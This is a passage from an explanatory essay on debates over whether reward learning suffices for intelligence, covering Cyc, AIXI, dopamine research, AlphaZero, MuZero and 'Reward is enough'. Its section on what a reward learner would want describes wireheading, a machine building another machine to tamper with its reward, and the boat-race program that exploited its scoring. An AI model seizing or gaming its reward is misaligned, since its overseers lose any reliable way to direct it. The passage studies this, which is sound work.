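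Cyc was an attempt to write down what such programs had in common. Douglas Lenat began it in Austin, Texas, in 1984 to give a computer the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it, such as the fact that people stop buying things after they die. His staff wrote these facts in a formal logical language, and an inference program combined them. From that fact and the fact that Fred died in 2005, the program can conclude that Fred did not buy a car in 2007, even though nobody wrote that down. The staff also divided the facts into contexts, so that Dracula can be a vampire in the context of a novel without contradicting the everyday fact that there are no vampires.

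In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. By 1995 his team had spent about a hundred person-years and entered about a million statements. By 2017 Cyc held some 24.5 million, roughly a hundred times the original minimum, after more than 1,000 person-years. It had commercial and government customers, and one application helped Cleveland Clinic researchers search patient records. But it never came close to general competence, and the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it a catastrophic failure.

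Lenat defended Cyc with a theory of learning. He had written two learning programs, AM and Eurisko, and both had made interesting discoveries and then stalled. He concluded that a program can easily learn only what it almost knows already, so people would have to write the first few million facts before the program could learn the rest by reading. He hoped to reach that point within about ten years, but people were still entering facts decades later. In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Cyc differently, arguing that a person can inspect every step of its reasoning, whereas a trained language model may give a fluent answer with no reliable explanation.

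Cyc is better evidence for Welch's claim about authors than any expert system, because its builders had decades and aimed for breadth. But one project cannot show that writing intelligence by hand is impossible. Lenat's staff did not write behaviour directly but wrote facts and methods of inference from which the program worked out its answers, and they still could not write enough of them.

### Locks, clues and categories

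Several people in the newsgroup accepted much of this but rejected Welch's alternative. Doc O'Leary agreed that chess programs had taught researchers little about intelligence, but objected to Welch's definition of intelligence as any process of reinforcement learning. Under this definition, TD-Gammon and biological evolution are both intelligent, as Welch readily agreed. O'Leary replied that learning and thinking differ. A child can learn a great deal about Santa Claus and still need intelligence to work out whether he exists. The definition also makes it true by stipulation that intelligence comes from reward, but no definition can establish Welch's substantive claim that a good enough reward learner, living among people, would come to do everything people do.

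O'Leary also asked for results. Welch's best example, TD-Gammon, was almost twenty years old. O'Leary proposed training a learner on chess, having it play Go, and comparing it with the same learner without the chess training. Welch answered that partial success would be invisible, just as someone guessing a 20-letter password can have 19 letters right and still be locked out. O'Leary pointed out that the inventor of a perpetual-motion machine could say the same, and that intelligence comes in degrees, since some dogs are smarter than others. DQN could learn many games without a separate program for each, as O'Leary had demanded, but its networks shared nothing between games, so it did not pass his transfer test.

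A participant who posted as casey used a similar example, a combination lock, to argue that no algorithm of the kind Welch wanted could exist. He said that learning succeeds only where a problem has constraints that make it simpler than it looks, and that a lock has none. Welch replied with a program that finds the square root of 2 to 1,000 decimal places. Random guessing would take about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, but a program needs only about 3,300 if it repeatedly squares the midpoint of the remaining range, checks whether the result is too high or too low, and discards half the range.

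Welch and casey were using "high-dimensional" in different senses. Welch meant that a problem has too many states to visit, while casey meant that learning about one state doesn't help with another. A 20-letter password has 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, possibilities. If the lock opens only for the complete password, a thief can do no better than try them one by one. If it clicks whenever a letter is right, he needs at most 26 × 20 = 520 attempts. Reward learning depends on partial feedback like these clicks. Welch conceded that without constraints there would be nothing to learn, so his missing algorithm could be general only over worlds that provide enough clues.

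Daryl McCullough had raised a related problem in the discussion that Venzke started. Real situations never repeat exactly, so a learner must sort them into categories before reward can teach it anything. If reward also teaches the categories, the learner needs some earlier way of sorting its experience. McCullough concluded that a learner must start with some unlearned assumptions, such as that events close together in space or time are more likely to be causally related. DQN's designers built in similar assumptions when they chose convolutional layers and grouped successive frames. But DQN learned its categories and its policy together, so McCullough was wrong if he meant that the categories must be complete before reward learning starts.

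### Could reward control a whole mind?

In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, written around 2016, the artificial general intelligence researcher Richard Loosemore argued that reward could not control a whole mind. He accepted that it works on small problems, where the reward is clear and the useful sequences of actions are short. But in a human life, the reward may come years after the actions that earned it, and the possible sequences of actions are practically endless.

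One of Loosemore's examples is a student in a library solving an equation with L'Hôpital's rule, a method from calculus. She could instead jump on the table and sing, or drive home for a sandwich. Loosemore thought it absurd to suppose that she uses the rule because she once tried it at random and was rewarded. As an illustration, if she chose from a thousand possible actions every minute, there would be 1,000⁶⁰ = 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences of actions in an hour. He similarly objected that nobody goes through college several times at random, gets a good job years later and so learns to go again.

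He anticipated the reply that a learner could have memories, models and analysis as well as a reward signal. He said behaviourist psychologists had added such machinery to their theories until it provided the whole explanation and their colleagues stopped talking about reward. This is his best point, and it applies to Welch. If a student's understanding of calculus explains what she does, calling her a reward-trained machine adds little.

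Loosemore's definition of reinforcement learning rules out thinking, because it requires a creature to try actions blindly and strengthen whichever ones precede a reward. A commenter on the essay replied that a modern learner can use any method to predict future reward and then choose the action with the best prediction. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used neural networks to pick out a few sequences of moves worth examining instead of trying them all. Sutton's Dyna had combined reward learning with planning 26 years earlier. A learner also doesn't have to wait for the final reward, because things that have led to reward before become rewarding themselves. Psychologists call these things secondary reinforcers. For example, a student who has learned to value good marks or solving an equation gets a reward every few minutes.

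These replies leave a difficulty. A learner can discover that something leads to reward only after reaching the reward at least once, and DQN never did in Montezuma's Revenge. People avoid many such searches by using instructions. The student knows L'Hôpital's rule because a teacher or a book told her, through what Turing had called an unemotional channel. Casey made much the same point against Welch, arguing that most of what makes modern people capable took many brains and many generations to discover and is passed on through language. Welch answered that a child born 50,000 years ago could probably have learned calculus if someone had taught it, so the difference lay in the surroundings, not the learner. He may well be right about the child, but if the child would still need teaching, reward learning alone does not explain how anyone comes to know calculus.

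Unusually, Loosemore also made forecasts that people can check. He claimed that the computing power needed for reward learning grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task:

| Task | Computing power needed, according to Loosemore |
|---|---|
| Balancing a stick | A hobbyist's circuit board |
| Flying a model helicopter | A personal computer |
| Playing Go or Atari games | Tens of thousands of processor cores |
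| Getting by in the world like a rat | More than all the computers on Earth |
| Cooking a meal | All the computers in the local galactic cluster |
| Being as clever as Winnie the Pooh | A computer made from every molecule in the universe |

The row for Atari games was already wrong. In early 2016 DeepMind researchers trained networks on those games with 16 processor cores and got better results than DQN. In 2021 a group at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross rough ground in about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, and the policy worked on the real machine. In 2022 a team at Berkeley trained another four-legged robot to stand up and walk in about an hour without a simulator. None of this amounts to an artificial rat, which would also have to find food, remember its way home and avoid being eaten, but the computing required did not grow as fast as Loosemore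 predicted. Large language models are evidence against his prediction further up his scale, although they get most of their abilities from predicting text before developers train them on rewards.

### What a reward learner would want

Ben Goertzel, another researcher in artificial general intelligence, raised a different objection in a May 2009 blog post. He described reward-seeking as planning for a future that the agent will consider good when it gets there, and contrasted this with pursuing a future that the agent considers good now. A reward-seeking agent can succeed easily by taking control of its own reward signal and setting it to the maximum. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Since most people want things other than their own pleasure, Goertzel concluded that people are not reward learners in this sense.

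Tyler (2009), in *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*, replied that a machine trained by reward need not come to believe that reward is its goal. If collecting gold has always brought reward, it may conclude that its purpose is to collect gold, and it would then regard wireheading as a way of failing. He suggested making the belief permanent by giving it a prior probability of 1. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a belief H after some evidence E is

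P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not H) · P(not H)]

If P(H) is 1, then P(not H) is 0, and the updated probability of H is always 1 for any evidence that H does not rule out completely. The machine can therefore never revise its belief in H. But a person has to write that belief into the machine, so Tyler's remedy adds a hand-written part to a trained system.

Welch agreed with Goertzel about the danger, although he still thought that people are reward learners. He expected that any machine would wirehead itself if it fully understood its own construction and had the means. A designer could make tampering painful, but a clever machine might build a second machine to do the tampering. Tyler agreed that pain would not work, and wanted instead to prevent the machine from seeking pleasure.

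Goertzel's objection concerns whether a reward-trained machine would keep doing what its builders wanted. It does not show that reward learning fails to produce intelligence, since seizing a reward signal takes considerable intelligence. A simpler version of the problem appeared in 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average. The program had found a way to earn points that its trainers did not intend, without tampering with the reward signal.

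### AIXI: reward without a table

When O'Leary complained that nobody had a formal definition of intelligence, Welch referred him to a book by Marcus Hutter. Hutter's theory is an odd ally for someone who thinks of the brain as an associative memory. Its ideal agent, AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, seeks reward and nothing else, but reward does not gradually shape a stored policy. AIXI works out each action afresh by considering every program that could be generating its experience:

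aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a is an action, x is what the agent perceives after it, including the reward r, and m is the last step the agent considers. The final sum runs over every program q that produces exactly the perceptions x₁ to xₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in binary digits. Each extra digit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will choose the same way at every later step.

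Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen. One is 10 digits long and the other 12, so their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 80% and 20%. In the shorter program, the left button always pays 1 and the right button pays nothing. In the longer one, left pays nothing and right pays 3. The agent has two presses remaining. After the first, it will know which program is correct and can press the better button. If it presses left first, its expected total is 0.8 × (1 + 1) + 0.2 × (0 + 3) = 2.2. If it presses right first, the expected total is 0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (3 + 3) = 2.0. So it presses left, and 0.6 of the 2.2 comes from being able to switch to the right button if left pays nothing.

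Like every agent, AIXI defines a table from histories to actions, but it contains nothing like that table. It chooses actions using a short formula that Hutter wrote by hand, which amounts to planning. An agent can therefore learn from reward in an unfamiliar world without containing the kind of mapping that the old argument describes.

No computer can run AIXI, because the formula requires the results of infinitely many programs, some of which never stop, and no general method can tell which ones those are. Hutter described a version limited to programs of at most l digits that run for at most t steps, but it needs on the order of t · 2^l steps for each action. For programs of only 100 digits, 2^l is about 10³⁰. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a practical approximation that uses a much narrower family of prediction models instead of the set of all programs, and randomly samples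 possible futures instead of doing the full calculation. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

Even the ideal agent, AIXI, depends on its designer's choice of programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice can ruin AIXI. If a very short program in the chosen language describes a world where any departure from a particular policy leads to endless misery, the agent may follow that policy forever and never find out that the misery would not happen.

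### The brain as a reward learner

The brain was Welch's proof that his missing algorithm exists. Some of the best evidence for him comes from dopamine, a chemical signal in the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from the cells that release it while monkeys received drops of juice. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the cells behave like the error in reward learning,

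δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where V is the reward that the animal expects from a situation onwards (leaving out the discount factor). At first the juice is a surprise, so r is 1, both values are 0, and the error is 1. The cells fire when the juice arrives. After a light has come before the juice many times, the light has a value of 1. The error is now 1 when the light unexpectedly comes on, and 1 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives. The cells fire at the light and ignore the juice. If the juice fails to come, the error is −1, and their firing drops below its usual rate. Loosemore's statement that reward learning had become irrelevant to explanations of human cognition overlooked two decades of this research.

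Other experiments show that animals do more than store values. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats explore a maze for ten days with no food in it. They put food at the end on the eleventh day, and by the next day these rats made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. The rats had evidently learned the layout without a reward. In 2004 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that such knowledge exists to serve reward learning. In his view, a brain needs a simulation of the world to work out which action earned a delayed reward, and reasoning is what this simulation does. Welch could use this proposal to explain how the student in the library tries out methods in her head, but would have to give up the idea that sensations map directly to actions.

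In a 2015 essay on the brain as a universal learning machine, Jake Cannell defended a position close to Welch's. He argued that all significant mental algorithms are learned, and that evolution supplies the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small set of simple built-in circuits. In one of the standard experiments supporting this view, researchers redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual area do, and the ferrets could use them to see. This fits Welch's claim that one general module could learn to hear or to see depending on its input. However, the rewired maps were less orderly than normal ones, so the areas may not be entirely interchangeable.

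Supporters of general learning also appeal to the size of the genome. Its about 3 billion letters can hold at most 6 billion bits, too few to list the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. But a short program can generate an enormous table, as the universal-plans dispute showed, so the genome could still specify a good deal of structure by rule. How much it does specify is the subject of a longer debate about innateness.

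Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, divided the brain more sharply in a 2022 series of essays. In his account, over nine tenths of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out with no useful content and learns within a lifetime. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains specific circuits built by the genome. These circuits supply the rewards for learning, and so determine what a person comes to care about.

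One of Byrnes's favourite experiments illustrates the division. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a certain lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to turn away from it. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it before tasting salt in their new state. A table of past rewards would have contained only a negative value for that lever. The rats seem to have combined a learned prediction that salt was coming with an inborn sense of salt's value that depended on the state of their bodies.

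If Byrnes is right, Welch was mostly right about how people acquire their skills. But something closer to a hard-coded program generates the brain's reward signal, which is not a simple number supplied from outside. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that program, and a designer who wanted a machine with human motives would have to write or copy it.

### Systems that build themselves

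Kristinn Thórisson, who works on artificial general intelligence at Reykjavik University, shared Welch's view of hand-writing but drew a different conclusion. In papers from 2009 to 2012, he argued that engineers had reached the limit of what he called constructionist methods, in which people design separate modules and join them. In his view, a general intelligence would have too many parts, interacting in too many ways, for any team to manage. He proposed that people write only a small seed and let the system build and reorganise the rest of its architecture as it gains experience.

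He did not think reward and a large network would be enough. A system that rebuilds itself must be able to inspect its own workings, so he wanted it to be made of very many small, explicit pieces that it could test and replace individually. It would also need to keep track of time and decide what deserved its limited attention.

With Eric Nivel and others, Thórisson built a system called AERA along these lines. Its knowledge consists of small models, each of which predicts that one event will follow another under certain conditions. AERA adds models when it fails to predict an event, drops those that keep failing, and chains the rest backwards from a goal to decide what to do. In its main demonstration, it watched for about twenty hours as two people acted out a television interview about recycling. It then took either part, asking or answering questions and pointing at objects at suitable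 moments, although nobody had written rules of grammar or turn-taking for it. The seed did contain the goals of the interview and some basic knowledge of the scene, and the vocabulary was small.

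## 2016–2021: learning and built-in knowledge in games

The two designs are easier to compare by experiment in chess and Go than in general intelligence, where people disagree about what would count as success. Researchers have tried both designs on these games, the resulting programs can play each other, and nobody disputes who won. Players measure strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means the stronger side should score about 75% of the points.

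### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. The machine linked 30 computers, each with 16 chess chips. It examined an average of 200 million positions a second, according to its designers' slides for the Hot Chips conference.

Like Samuel's checkers program, Deep Blue looked ahead, scored the positions it reached and worked backwards. A chess player has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight turns ahead leads to 35⁸ positions, over two trillion, which would have taken Deep Blue about three hours. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. Suppose the program has found that one move keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent take its queen. It can drop the second move at once, because the opponent's other replies cannot make that move any better. If the program always examines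 the best moves first, it needs to search only about three million positions, which takes less than a fiftieth of a second. Hand-written rules for guessing which moves to examine first can therefore make the search much faster.

The scoring was hand-written too. The chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and the team set most of the weights by hand. According to the slides, the team aimed to encode every evaluation term from chess books and add terms for every known weakness of computers. For example, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin noticed that the machine exchanged pawns too early when it had a rook behind them. The designers then gave it credit for a rook on a file that a later exchange could open, so it could delay the exchange.

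In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu credit the victory to the complex evaluation function as well as to the speed and depth of the search. Deep Blue, a hard-coded program, also used lookup tables: an opening book of about 4,000 positions prepared by grandmasters, and databases of perfect play for endings with five or fewer pieces.

### AlphaGo

Go was much harder to program by hand. The board has 361 points, a player often has about 250 legal moves, and the value of a stone depends on other stones that may be far away. Nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for the game.

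DeepMind's AlphaGo combined two trained networks with a hand-written tree search. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the policy network, which gives each move a probability, first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself for reward. The value network learned to predict the winner of these self-play games. The search used the policy network to pick moves worth examining, and judged positions by combining the value network's predictions with quick playouts to the end of the game. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

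Reward contributed less to these victories than it might seem. The networks received hand-made features of the position, such as how close each group of stones was to capture. To choose moves for the search, DeepMind used the policy network trained only to imitate people. The reward-trained version played better on its own but worked less well inside the search, perhaps because people consider a wider range of moves. Reward helped mainly by training the network that played the games from which the value network learned.

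In 2017 AlphaGo Zero used no human games, hand-made features or playouts. It started with random moves and had only the rules and the positions of the stones. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, which used human games and hand-made features, by 89 to 11.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard professional corner sequences and later tended to play previously unknown variations instead. However, it was slow to learn about ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

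### How search teaches the network

DeepMind then applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a position and outputs a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

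Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, P is the network's probability for that move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N(s) is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the averages along the path. The second term shrinks as a move is tried more often, so the search also tries moves to which the network gave a low probability.

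Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search finds that their average values are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.30. With c at 1.25, the third move ends up with about 82% of the 800 simulations, the first with 13% and the second with 5%. These shares, π, become the program's new probabilities for choosing a move. After the game, training changes the network's parameters θ to reduce

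(z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result and k is a small constant that discourages large parameters. The middle term compares the network's first guess with the outcome of the search. In the example it is about 2.01, and it would fall to 0.58 if the network gave the same probabilities as the search. Training therefore raises the third move's probability from 10% towards 82%.

The next search starts from a better guess, wastes fewer simulations and can look further ahead, so it produces a better target for the network. The results of finished games keep the value estimates tied to real wins and losses. Turing had pointed out how little information a reward can carry, and a win, draw or loss conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per game. AlphaZero gets far more than this from each game, because its search uses the rules and the network's estimates to compute a detailed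 training target for every position.

### Matches with and without search

In its first match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual time limit of one minute a move. In 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported a longer match under tournament conditions. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of only about 52 Elo points. It also won a match in which it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

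AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. The difference in computation was much smaller, because AlphaZero's large network did far more arithmetic per position and ran on four specialized chips. Even so, the trained network was clearly better than Stockfish at choosing which positions to examine. AlphaZero also scored 91.2% against the champion shogi program Elmo. It won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, although AlphaGo Zero had used rotations and reflections of the board to get eight times as much training data from each game.

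DeepMind measured how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 when it played the move its network rated highest without searching. By the usual formula, a player 2,130 points weaker should score about one point in 200,000 games, though that figure is an extrapolation. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search and had a rating of 3,144. Training had therefore produced an excellent mapping from positions to moves, but the program needed hand-written search to become superhuman. Some later chess networks look ahead without a search program, so training can supply some of this ability too.

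DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of three games: chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* suggests that the network's structure must contain something general, since the same structure could learn all three.

### MuZero learns the rules

AlphaZero's search relied on a perfect simulator of the game, which people had written. In most real situations nobody has one. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with three trained functions:

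s⁰ = h(observations so far)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the program's observations into an internal state. The function g takes an internal state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The function f predicts good moves and the eventual result from any internal state. The tree search can then explore imagined moves without using the rules.

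MuZero is trained only to predict moves, values and rewards accurately for up to five imagined steps, so its internal state doesn't have to look like a chessboard or contain enough information to redraw one. It still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Go, its learned model also performed well in searches of ten seconds, about a hundred times as long as those in training.

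MuZero also played 57 Atari games and beat the best earlier model-free learner at 42 of them. Search mattered less here than in Go, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation per action. But when Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same network on Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning, without search, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. So search helped during training even in a game where the trained program hardly needed it to play well. Like DQN, though, MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

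People wrote less of MuZero than of AlphaZero, but they still supplied the tree search, the network architecture and the list of possible actions. In board games, the program could also check which moves were legal in the current position.

### Stockfish adopts a network

Stockfish and AlphaZero later grew more alike. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network called an NNUE, a type Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. Each input stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on e4". With 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece and 64 squares for each of those, there are 40,960 combinations, but at most 30 apply at once. Most moves change only a few of them, so the program can adjust the first layer's totals instead of recalculating them. This makes the network fast enough for a search that examines tens of millions of positions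 a second.

The developers trained the first of these networks to predict the scores that Stockfish's own search had given to a vast number of positions, rather than training it directly on reward. That search used the hand-written evaluation function, so the network learned partly from the function it was replacing. The new version of Stockfish was roughly 100 Elo points stronger. Later networks learned largely from data produced by Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that copied AlphaZero's method. In 2024 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation function.

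Stockfish's developers kept its hand-written search, with its alpha-beta pruning and many rules for skipping unpromising moves. They test each change to these rules in thousands of games between the old and new versions, so even the hand-written part of Stockfish is partly trained. Stockfish has led most rankings since 2020, with Leela among its closest rivals, and both combine a trained network with a hand-written search.

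| Program | Mainly written by hand | Mainly trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Search, features, weights, opening book | Very little |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, tree search, input features, network shape | Move choice from human games, values from self-play |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules, tree search, network shape, encoding of moves | Move choice and values from self-play |
| MuZero (2019) | Tree search, network shape, list of actions | Move choice, values and a model of the game |
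| Stockfish (since 2024) | Rules, alpha-beta search, network shape | Evaluation of positions |

### The Bitter Lesson

In his short essay "The Bitter Lesson", published in March 2019, Richard Sutton drew on seventy years of AI research to argue that methods that can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on what people know about a subject. Built-in knowledge helps at first, so researchers keep adding it, but the gains level off while computers keep getting cheaper. If computing power doubles every two years, a researcher has about a thousand times as much after twenty years, and no team can build a thousand times as much knowledge into a program in that time.

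Sutton gave four examples. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. In Go, search and learning from self-play did the same twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, convolutional networks replaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes. He concluded that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, and said that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

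Sutton's argument differs from the old argument for reward training because it also covers search, a method that people write. He counts Deep Blue's victory as evidence, but it is an awkward example because its designers had tried to build in everything they could find in chess books. Stockfish supports him more clearly. Its developers discarded the part that contained the most chess knowledge and kept the search, although the search still contains many chess-specific rules. Sutton's essay also relies on a few well-known successes and leaves out projects in which more computing power didn't help.

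Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He argued that the celebrated learning systems still depended on human ingenuity, but in different places. People had built assumptions about images into convolutional networks, and had collected and labelled the training images. He added that growth in computing power was slowing and that large-scale training used a great deal of energy.

In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested Brooks's main example by training networks without most of the assumptions built into convolutional networks. These networks did worse than convolutional ones when trained on about a million images, but slightly better when trained on 300 million. Brooks was right that built-in knowledge had been important, but in this case a large amount of training data could replace it, as Sutton would have expected.

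### Innateness

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a similar objection to DeepMind in a 2018 paper, "Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence". DeepMind described its program as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus pointed out that people had built in the tree search and that the program had not learned it from data. He described a mind as a function of four things,

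cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank-slate theory makes the first three as small as possible. Marcus thought that general intelligence would need much more, and he listed ten candidates, including representations of objects, places, causes and lasting individuals, and operations on variables like those in algebra.

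The Elo ratings support Marcus about the search. MuZero, which came after his paper, showed that training could replace a hand-written simulator, but it kept the tree search. These games give less support to his list, because AlphaZero succeeded without most of the items on it. But board games require little of the knowledge on that list, so success at chess does not show that a household robot could do without it.

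In "A Critique of Pure Learning" (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals do not start as blank slates. Many can do difficult things almost as soon as they are born. A foal walks within hours, and a young spider can hunt without being taught. Innate behaviour can also be very specific. Deer mice dig short burrows, while oldfield mice dig long ones with an escape tunnel, even when raised in cages with nowhere to dig. By crossing the two species, researchers traced the differences to a few regions of the genome.

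Zador argued that animals learn quickly because evolution has already supplied most of the structure. In his view, the genome contains compact rules for wiring the brain, and this "genomic bottleneck" favours circuits that are useful in many situations. Supporters of general learning also appeal to the small size of the genome, but they draw a different conclusion from it.

Zador's examples are evidence against the old argument's view of the brain as a general learner shaped by reward during its lifetime. They do not show that a person must write the missing structure, because evolution produces such structure without an author. It selects genes by their results, which resembles training by reward. But anyone who counts evolution as training must include in that training the experience of countless animals over hundreds of millions of years.

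### "Reward is enough"

The strongest modern case for reward is "Reward is enough" (2021), in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. One of their examples is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it would have to recognise and handle pebbles, find beaches, understand tides and perhaps persuade people to help. They argued that in a world as rich as ours, almost any goal calls for many abilities, so a sufficiently good learner would acquire them. Alexander lists the abilities they discuss in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* as knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation.

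Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, called the proposal circular and so vague that it was almost meaningless. If intelligence means achieving goals and reward measures success, the claim, like Welch's, is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it.

The charge is fair to one version of the hypothesis. Take any policy f, including that of an ideally intelligent machine, and define the reward after each history h as

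r(h, a) = 1 if a = f(h), and 0 otherwise

An agent that maximises this reward behaves exactly like f. A suitable reward therefore exists for any intelligent behaviour, but to write it in this form a person must already know what the intelligent machine would do. The claim in the pebble example is more interesting because collecting pebbles is easy to define without mentioning language or social skill, so someone could test whether those abilities appear. If they did not, a supporter could still blame a weak learner or a poor environment. The hypothesis can be refuted only once somebody specifies the learner, the environment and the amount of training.

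Roitblat also argued that reward selects among actions but cannot create them. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly like a bat, however much it would gain. AlphaZero could not stack the stones or throw the board on the floor, because its designers had fixed the possible moves. This is true of single actions, but a program can produce new behaviour by putting familiar actions in a new order, as AlphaGo Zero did with its corner sequences. Roitblat doubted that AlphaZero could learn a game like Monopoly or parchisi. AlphaZero could not handle dice, but TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by reward in the 1990s, and a version of MuZero learned it in 2022. People had to redesign the program first, which supports Roitblat's broader point that people still decide how to represent each new kind of problem.

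### Could reward learning design itself?

Alexander looked for an ability that Silver and his co-authors had left out, and chose one they have themselves, the ability to design reward learners. If reward is enough to produce every human ability, it must be enough to produce this one, so some environment should be able to train an agent to write the code for another reward learner. An agent that only updates its own parameters does not count, just as a person who reads a book has not designed a new person.

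Alexander considered whether people can design good enough reward learners and whether reward learning can do so too. If both can, he thought, the hypothesis has strong support. If people can but reward learning cannot, reward is insufficient for at least one part of human intelligence. If people cannot, reward is not a practical route to general intelligence for them. He took no position on which case is correct.

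Research since then provides a partial answer. In 2025 a DeepMind team reported that a program had discovered a learning rule by adjusting it to raise the rewards of many agents in many environments. On the Atari games, the rule outperformed human-designed rules, including MuZero's. But people chose the form that the rule could take and built the system that searched for it, so the program did not design a complete learner in Alexander's sense. Such a search also takes a lot of computation, because judging one design means training at least one agent. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours on thousands of chips, and trying 10,000 designs one after another at that rate would take over ten years.

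### One number for every goal

Another objection is to reinforcement learning's usual assumption that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a dogma and discuss a proof by Michael Bowling and colleagues of when it holds. A person's preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about how preferences treat time.

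Some reasonable goals break these axioms. The first requires a person to rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them, but some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure. Another axiom conflicts with common attitudes to risk, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. Suppose someone can choose between these prizes:

- A: $1 million for certain.
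- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

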